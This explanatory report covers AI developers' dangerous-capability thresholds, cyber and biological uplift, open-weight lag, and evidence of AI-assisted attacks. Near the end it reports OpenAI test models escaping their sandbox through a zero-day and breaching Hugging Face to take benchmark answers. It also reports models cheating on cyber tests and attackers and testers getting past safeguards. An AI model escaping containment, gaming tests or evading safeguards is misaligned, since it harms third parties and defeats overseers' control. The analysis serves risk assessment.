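# How industries, police and regulators should respond when several AI developers reach the same dangerous capability level

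## What is "dangerous uplift", and which models provide it?

Dangerous uplift is the extra ability to do serious harm that an AI model gives a person, beyond what that person could do with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. AI developers look for it mainly in cyberattacks and the making of biological or chemical weapons. The best-known developers are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their strongest products are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, a developer normally tests it for dangerous abilities and publishes the findings in a document called a system card. In their 2026 system cards, OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that their models had some of these abilities.

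### Help compared with what?

A model's uplift depends on who is asking, what they want to do and what else they could have used. Suppose that of a hundred people who have never held a wrench, eighty could fix a dripping tap in an afternoon with a search engine and a few videos, and eighty-five could do it with a chatbot. Even if the chatbot gave all hundred a flawless answer, its uplift is only five repairs, plus any time it saved. If the same people had to read a letter in seventeenth-century Dutch handwriting, the chatbot might raise the number who succeed from two to seventy. A plumber would gain nothing from its advice about the tap.

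That last part requires choosing which other tools count. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch site, quotes OpenAI's biology threshold, which compares the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in general use. The date matters because if rival chatbots counted among the tools people already have, each developer could correctly report that its new model added almost nothing, and the whole industry could reach a dangerous level without any one company's test detecting it. The drawback is that a rating measured from 2021 doesn't show how much this month's release adds to last month's.

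The uplift documented so far is limited to a few tasks and does not amount to general superiority over people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has uneven abilities. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) places the model at the company's top level for computer attacks, at the level below that for biology and chemistry, and at neither level for speeding up AI research. Within biology, the model does well on questions about fixing a failed laboratory procedure but falls short on every current test of designing something new.

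In biology the uplift is also moderate, meaning that it gives some people real help but does not produce mass harm by itself. A person with good advice still has to obtain materials and make the procedure work, and OpenAI suspects that the practical skill this takes is one of the main bottlenecks for beginners. "Moderate" describes the uplift for computer attacks less well, because a model at OpenAI's top cyber level can, by definition, find and exploit flaws without human guidance. The amount of harm then depends on how well the target is defended and whether anything prevents people from using the model that way.

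### Safeguards, and models without them

A safeguard is a measure a developer takes to stop or detect misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate automated filters, scan the conversation for forbidden content. Further checks run afterwards to find and disrupt abusers. OpenAI also gives accounts that look risky a model that refuses a wider range of requests.

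Developers have reason to use more than one layer of safeguards because the layers can fail separately. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model before its November release. One test task asked for help evading the checks that DNA sellers run on orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that an early variant rarely refused this when the classifiers were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Versions with the full set of safeguards had always refused, so the other safeguards would probably have protected the public even without the fix, but with one layer fewer than OpenAI intended.

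Most of this protection works only because the developer runs the model on computers it controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system. The classifiers do not come with the download, and a user with some skill can train the refusals away. The developer also cannot withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it. Two models with the same abilities can therefore pose very different dangers, which a rating of ability alone does not show.

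### From a worry to a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance by a developer or regulator, at which extra protections are needed. Companies set thresholds by working back from possible attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises them to write out specific scenarios, including the attacker, the weakness exploited, the technique and the damage, and then identify the stages at which AI assistance would be necessary or a large advantage. Tests should cover those stages.

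OpenAI's biology tests follow this pattern. They test troubleshooting, on the premise that this is what holds beginners back, and base the pass mark on a strong human expert's score. One test has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The pass mark is 31%, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scored, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 56%. Staff decide the rating by judging all the results together, so passing doesn't settle it. They treat the scores as a lower bound because a determined user might get more out of the model than the testers did.

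OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and no longer uses the "medium" rating found in older articles. Older articles also refer to Anthropic's numbered AI Safety Levels, which the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now leaves to an appendix. Version 3.4 of that policy took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, dated 17 April, centres on "critical capability levels". An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains these as the points where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. With the April version, Google DeepMind (2025) also added "tracked capability levels" in some fields.

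| Developer and level | Biology: who can do what | Computer attacks: who can do what | Protection that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with basic technical training gets meaningful help to create a known threat | Attackers lose the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of their operations | Safeguards against misuse before public release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert gets help to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model does all the engineering alone | The model, without human help, builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal | Stronger safeguards, starting during development and internal use |
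| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | CB-1: someone with a basic technical background gets meaningful help to make a known weapon. CB-2: the model stands in for the rare experts a new weapon requires | Outside the CB scale; Anthropic reports cyber tests separately | Biological safeguards on the public model; direct access to the Mythos version for vetted users only |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Heightened risk of severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse | Heightened risk of severe harm from cyber misuse | A mitigation approach and a recommended security level for each |

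OpenAI and Anthropic define their lower biology levels similarly, as helping a beginner make a known weapon. At the upper level, OpenAI considers whether the model can make an expert more capable, while Anthropic considers whether it can replace one. A model that made a skilled team much faster but still needed the team might well be closer to OpenAI's upper level, Critical, than to Anthropic's, CB-2.

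Other developers publish similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what these policies share, including an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready. METR also stresses that each policy takes its own approach to risk. A "High" rating at one company therefore can't be converted directly into a level at another.

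### Crossed, or not ruled out

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability in two stages, less than a month apart. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability, because Astra's test results were too strong to support a confident no. By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI believed that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. It was the first model to get that designation, about seven months after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber. The finding rests mainly on the company's own experts, who watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The outside tester Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets.

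The difference between the two statements was small for OpenAI, which tightened its controls at the first without waiting for the second. Outsiders have more reason to distinguish them, because a company that acts on suspicion will sometimes rate a model's capabilities too highly.

Astra's biology rating may be such a case. The model beat the pass mark on three of the four tests for the High level, so OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, adding that laboratory studies might still change the conclusion. One of the three passes depends on counting refusals as correct answers, which OpenAI does to avoid underestimating what the model knows. Astra declined to answer many questions about practical know-how, and it scored 90% with refusals counted as correct but 63% without, against a pass mark of 80%. OpenAI also thinks that this test and one other may have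 become too easy to be informative. Without those two, there is one clear pass and one clear fail. That is enough to justify keeping the safeguards on, but it is rather weak evidence that a novice could now make a weapon. The result for the Critical level was clearer, since Astra passed none of the four current tests.

OpenAI has since given the same ratings to lower-tier models. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in that family as High in both fields, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) that both are Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry. The biology rating does not seem to reflect a leap, as SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra relative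 to earlier models and no distinct step up.

Anthropic's wording on CB-1 has become firmer over the year. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it *treats* the model as having CB-1 capabilities, and it used the same verb for Claude Opus 5. It judged that the later Mythos 5.1 *has* them. Anthropic has judged each time that the model does not reach CB-2, but with less and less confidence. It called the judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, like the skilled team in the comparison above. A model can seriously help experts and still fall below the CB-2 threshold, because that threshold is about replacing them. Smaller models can rate lower. Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 5 to provide limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

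These judgements apply to particular versions. Anthropic assesses each new model afresh, so the 5.1 rating does not automatically apply to its successor, Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results don't establish a rating for Gemini either, because Google DeepMind applies its own critical levels. A Gemini model with exactly Astra's scores could in principle fall above or below one of those levels.

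### What a rating leaves out

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, nearly all the consequences were inside the company. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and withheld new versions from staff until they had passed an alignment test, which checks whether the model stays within its instructions. It also put automated monitoring on all the model's tool-using work, with alerts that page a human who can stop it. The monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

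A bank's head of security who reads the same system card can gather that unknown software flaws are likely to surface faster than before. But the card contains no guidance on which of the bank's systems to repair first, how many days a repair may take, or how long payments could run on a backup. A DNA supplier can learn that a model meets CB-1, but not which orders to refuse. The ratings also don't identify suspects or define offences for the police. The frameworks are meant to govern the conduct of the companies that wrote them, so these gaps are not faults. Still, someone else has to work out what the ratings mean for banks, DNA suppliers and police, and for the most part this work hasn't been assigned to anyone.

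The levels are also less fixed than they look to outsiders. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as voluntary. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its own policy because, in Constantin's account, it no longer fits the systems the company is building. By then, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The law has begun to impose firmer requirements, and OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses duties under California's frontier AI statute and the EU's AI Act. But those duties, too, concern how OpenAI assesses and contains its own models.

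The dates in these announcements are probably more useful to an outside organisation than the levels. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. An organisation that began preparing at the "cannot rule out" announcement had 27 days before the release, compared with two days if it waited for "meets".

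## Why does it matter that several developers reach the same level?

An organisation that watches only one AI company's announcements can miss another company's model gaining the same ability. In April 2026, two companies reached a similar level of skill in computer attacks at almost the same time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much more capable at such attacks than earlier models, and then that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the average success rates on AISI's expert-level tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Both new models were well above the trend that AISI had measured up to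 February.

AISI thinks the hacking ability is a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If that is right, any developer that builds a good enough programming model will also give it the hacking ability, intentionally or not. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, later saw this happen in its own training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws rose steadily as training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. By August, four publicly released models had completed a simulated attack on a company network that only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had managed in the spring, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

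Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT. Anthropic's restriction surely protected the public less than it would have if nobody else had had a comparable model. But The Decoder goes too far in suggesting that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution, because GPT-5.5 did have safeguards, though AISI's testers got past them and OpenAI then had to strengthen them.

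### What a choice of models gives an attacker

Someone who wants help with an attack can open accounts with several developers and use whichever model provides it. If the models are about equally able, the attacker loses little by switching, so protection is only as strong as the weakest developer's safeguards. If one developer withdraws its model or bans the account, the attacker moves to another. The threat is shared because it comes from an ability that several developers' models have, so action against one developer does not remove it.

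This reasoning depends on two conditions. The models must be nearly equal in capability, because a developer that is well ahead denies attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere when it withholds its model. Attackers must also compare models from different developers, which a careless or hurried attacker may not do.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

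Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that four developers have equally capable models, and that each one's safeguards have a 0.2 probability of failing against an attacker who tries all four. If the failures are independent, all four sets of safeguards hold with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so the attacker gets help from at least one model with probability 0.59. If one developer withdraws its model, that probability falls to 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. The developer has given up an entire product to reduce the attacker's chances by ten percentage points. Making its safeguards perfect would have had the same effect.

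Now suppose that all four models stay on sale and someone adds a control at a chokepoint. A chokepoint is a step that every attacker of a given kind must take whichever model they used, such as ordering DNA or moving stolen money. If the control stops half of all attempts, the probability that an attacker gets help and gets past the control is half of 0.59, or about 0.30.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. Developers use similar layers of refusals and filters, so a method that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat the rest. If the failures are fully correlated, all four safeguards hold or all four fail, and the attacker gets help with probability 0.2 however many models there are, so withdrawing one of them would not reduce the risk, just as adding one would not increase it.

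| Illustrative measure | Four models, independent failures | Four models, fully correlated failures | Four models plus an equally capable open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| One developer withdraws its model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| All four developers halve their failure rate | 0.34 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| A chokepoint control stops half of all attempts | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

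The true figures for closed models, whose parameters stay private, probably lie between those in the first two columns. Withdrawing one model has little effect in either column. Joint action is nearly as effective as the chokepoint, but it requires all four developers to act.

The chokepoint performs well partly because it is assumed to stop half of all attempts. If failures are independent, a control has to stop about 17% of attempts to match the effect of withdrawing one model. People skilled enough to bypass a safeguard may also be better than average at bypassing a chokepoint, which would put the true figure above 0.30.

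The number of developers also helps to explain why one of them might hesitate to act alone. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that safeguards can make a product worse and that some developers will therefore release models without them. They expect developers' choices to vary more as the number of developers grows. A company that tightens its safeguards alone loses customers and removes only a small part of the danger.

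The last column assumes that a fifth developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Its safeguards can be removed, so an attacker who can run it always gets help. Nothing the other four developers do to their own models changes that, and only the chokepoint still reduces the risk.

### How long is the preparation window?

So far, the best open-weight models have come out some months after closed models of similar ability. This delay creates a preparation window, the time between a capability appearing in a model with restricted access or safeguards and becoming available without them. AISI first published an estimate of this window for cyberattacks in July 2026.

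AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their release dates. AISI tested each model on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that require ten years' experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on the simulated company network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

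GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was then the strongest open-weight model at computer attacks. On the short tasks it performed like the best closed models of four months earlier, and on the network it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had far fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them, which would make the real gap a little shorter.

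The open-weight models were also cheaper, so an attacker who waits for one avoids the safeguards and pays less. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far through the attack, so that comparison favors it. A fairer comparison is the short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, which cost $0.28 per task with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5.

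AISI warns that its result covers cyber only. The lag seems to vary with the kind of work. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A DNA supplier or a health ministry has no comparable measurement to plan by, and shouldn't use the cyber figure instead.

In July it was also unclear whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. The first evidence came from Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

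Moonshot then tried to limit the hacking skills of its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing it in October, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general programming material. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81% and the older K3 33.3%. DeepSeek's rival open-weight model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test.

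That last score limits what Moonshot's restraint could achieve, because anyone who found the trimmed Kimi too weak could download DeepSeek's model. The cuts didn't reduce the capability already available to attackers, but they did stop the best openly available score from rising by about five points. This is roughly what Moonshot intended, since the company told Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, that it aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

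Moonshot's principle has a weakness. According to Maier, the company justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that it is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but those closed models still have their safeguards. If every open-weight developer measures itself against the best closed model, the capability available without safeguards will rise each time a closed developer improves its product, even though every release satisfies the principle.

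AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5, which dates from June, on new and better-protected simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Mythos, but by November anyone could download a model that did as well on these tests.

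AISI judges that the gap "has broadly held". Even with a steady gap, the abilities available without safeguards keep rising because the leading closed models keep improving. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already had. Astra was released on 3 September, so if the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from only a handful of models, but it fits a forecast that Martin quotes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

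### Restrict the models, or prepare for them?

If attackers are a few months from gaining a dangerous capability, restricting models can delay them further, and preparing the people they will target can reduce the harm. Researchers disagree about whether restriction or preparation deserves more effort.

Bernardi and colleagues think that restricting AI models will become less effective, mainly because training is getting cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. A government restricting every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps eventually individuals. Restricting only the most advanced models of the day may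 stay practical for longer. Restrictions also hinder good uses. For example, a filter on virology questions stops students and medical researchers as well as would-be attackers.

So they want more work on adaptation, which means reducing the harm done by models people already have. One of their examples is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal secret documents. The company can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find, so that the criminal has trouble reaching them (*avoidance*). It can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few people open the sensitive files (*defence*). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that what the thief takes is worth less (*remedy*). These measures work equally well whichever company's model wrote the emails.

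Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, is more critical of restriction. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading is less realistic and more authoritarian than making good use of "adaptation buffers". The notes to *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describe these buffers as the time between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. This is nearly the same as the preparation window, and AISI has in effect measured one.

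The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", also want the main defences to be downstream of the model, in places such as email systems and software maintenance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which takes a similar view, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread took a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could partly enforce the limits because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Model parameters have no such bottleneck once they are on the internet.

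The main reply is that some harms are too large to absorb. Deaths in an epidemic are permanent, whereas a company can restore its computers from backups after an attack, at a price. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argue that restricting an AI capability is justified when the possible harm is high, other measures are insufficient and the restriction can be targeted narrowly. Anderljung is also the senior author of the paper by Bernardi and colleagues, which presents adaptation as a complement to restriction, not a replacement for it.

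By those tests, the case for restriction is stronger in biology than in most computer crime. Biology also has physical steps, such as buying DNA, that could serve as chokepoints, so a government can use both approaches there. Computer attacks have fewer obvious chokepoints. The closest may be the flaw in the target's software, since fixing it stops every attack that relies on it, whichever model the attacker used.

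Toner's strategy also requires some restriction on releasing models. If OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' parameters on the day of release, defenders would have no buffer. Keeping the strongest models closed is therefore useful even if it delays the spread of their capabilities by only five months, provided that people use the time. Restricting open-weight models would need the cooperation of the countries where their developers work, and China may be moving toward partial restrictions. Baptista reports that in October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. Restricting open-weight models would also hurt defenders, who can use them privately to check old software that rarely gets a security review.

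Nobody knows how much preparation is enough. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a country's readiness with indicators such as how quickly organisations install software updates and how large the stockpiles of medical supplies are. When they tried this on Australia, they found specific gaps, including weak stockpiling and a lack of screening for purchases of chemical and biological materials. But they had no agreed standard of adequate readiness, so they couldn't tell whether Australia was prepared overall. Some kinds of readiness also take much longer to improve than others. A bank can install an existing update well within five months, but a country would struggle to build a medical stockpile in that time, so it has to start before tests show that AI models have reached the dangerous capability level.

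## How much do current models help computer attackers?

In tests, the best current models can carry out a whole attack on a small, poorly defended network, and they can turn many known software flaws into working attacks. That would greatly help someone who could do neither. How much the models add to real attacks is less clear, because the tests mostly leave out the people who defend a network, and much of the evidence from real attacks comes from companies that sell AI or security.

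### The stages of an attack

An attacker usually has to study the target, break into one machine, gain more control over it, move from there to other machines, and then copy, lock or destroy something valuable, all while trying to avoid notice. Failure at any stage can end the attack, so a model that is good at only one stage mainly helps people who can already do the rest.

An attacker may get into the first machine through a stolen password, a deceived employee or a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw in an attack, and a patch is an update that fixes the flaw. Many flaws at worst crash a program until someone builds an exploit, which has traditionally been slow work for specialists. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so it has no patch.

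### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, covering everything after the first break-in. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's later post.

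With only ten attempts each, differences of this size could be luck. A second network, which imitates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer Mythos Preview finished the attack on that network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

Both networks are easier targets than most real ones. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

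AISI also measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the longest tasks that models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. At an 80% success rate, the limit for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded this faster trend in the spring.

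Nobody knows how much current models help computer attackers, because the tests were too easy for the models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. Other testers also found that their tests were too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the industry was already redesigning its measurements by July. At that time, US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up their own classified testing process.

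### From a known flaw to a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger-scale test of one difficult stage of an attack, turning a known flaw into a working exploit. It contains 898 cases based on real vulnerabilities in widely used programs, in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and related browsers, and in the core of the Linux operating system. For each case, the model received the flawed software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to build an exploit that ran code without permission. Other AI systems checked whether each exploit used the assigned flaw.

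| Model | Exploits using the assigned flaw | Successes through any flaw | Assigned-flaw exploits that still worked with standard protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |

The jump between generations is the most striking result. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved fewer than 2% of the cases, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, solved 17%. Mythos Preview was still adding successes when the researchers extended the time limit to six hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about 30 minutes.

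Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the assigned flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, but the difference between the models is less clear than these scores suggest. Both models often abandoned the assigned flaw and got in through another one. The main score excludes those cases, although they would still be useful to an attacker. When they are included, the two models score nearly the same. Anthropic also ran the tests of its own models and gave Mythos Preview an extra file of instructions. Each model solved some cases that the other did not, so an attacker with access to both would have had exploits for 186 of the assigned flaws, 29 more than with Mythos Preview alone.

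For the main test, which produced these counts, Wang and colleagues switched off the standard protections that make flaws in modern operating systems and browsers harder to exploit. When they repeated the successful cases with the protections on, about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits and over 80% of GPT-5.5's stopped working. Some of these failed cases might have succeeded with more attempts, since each model had only one try at each.

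The researchers also tested the models without the filters that the public faces. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any of the cases, and in 88% of them the filters blocked it before it had used any tools. This is good evidence that the filters stop a person who simply asks, but little evidence about whether they stop someone who works at getting past them, as AISI's testers had done with GPT-5.5.

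### Newer models

Models released since July do better on harder and more realistic targets. The security company Irregular tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no known route to success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker run commands on the server.

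Astra still solved none of the challenges in the hardest group. It also barely improved on Sol at evasion, with a success rate of 52% compared with 51%. Real networks have people and software looking for intruders, so defenders who monitor their systems have a reasonable chance of catching a model that has become much better at breaking in but not at hiding.

New releases don't always bring a jump like this. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the most severe flaws Sol found were ones GPT-5.5 had also found, at a similar or slightly lower cost. At Anthropic, the large difference is between product lines. The company reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, including ExploitGym.

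### What attackers have done with AI

Tests of a model's capabilities don't show what criminals use it for. The largest set of evidence on real use is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malicious software, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered.

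The users became more dangerous during the year by Anthropic's own measure, which scores each user from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the person poses, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. More users asked for help with live operations, including people with little or moderate skill. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28).

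The rise from 33% to 56% is weaker evidence than it looks. Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their score measures how worrying the misuse is but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The data also exclude attackers who evaded Anthropic's detection or used another company's model.

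One account in the study belonged to a group that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025 for spying on governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. The group received the maximum score of 100, although it did not use a wider range of techniques than many medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out much of the operation by itself, including deciding what to do next.

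The security company Gambit says that in another attack, between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, intruders used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help them break into nine Mexican government agencies. Live Science reports that they took 195 million identity and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. The first figure exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million, so it can't be a count of living citizens. Live Science refers to a small group of attackers, while Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes a single attacker.

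Gambit had found the attacker's conversations with Claude in material left publicly accessible, which is stronger evidence than a guess based on the style of the attack. The attacker lied in those conversations about the purpose of the work to get past Claude's safeguards. Gambit also had a reason to seek publicity, since it announced $61 million in funding on the same day. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) points to poor management of passwords and other credentials at the agencies, so the targets may have been fairly easy to breach.

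Neither case shows how much the models added, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved with older tools. The Mexican case does show that an attacker didn't need the most capable models, because the breach began about four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models broke into a real, defended company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack came from a test inside OpenAI, which was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype in an environment with no direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026). The models found a zero-day vulnerability in software within that environment and used it to get out. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers, broke into its systems and took the answers from a live database.

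AISI had seen a milder form of the same tendency. All five models it checked tried to cheat on its cyber tests. The Decoder reports that the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. Over a weekend, the intruder moved through several groups of internal servers and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it publishes. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and AI agents then went through more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models for this, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. It switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers.

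The incident provides some of the evidence missing from the simulated networks. It showed that AI models could get into a working company's systems without seeing the source code. It also showed that the defenders could detect and stop them, but only after the intrusion had spread.

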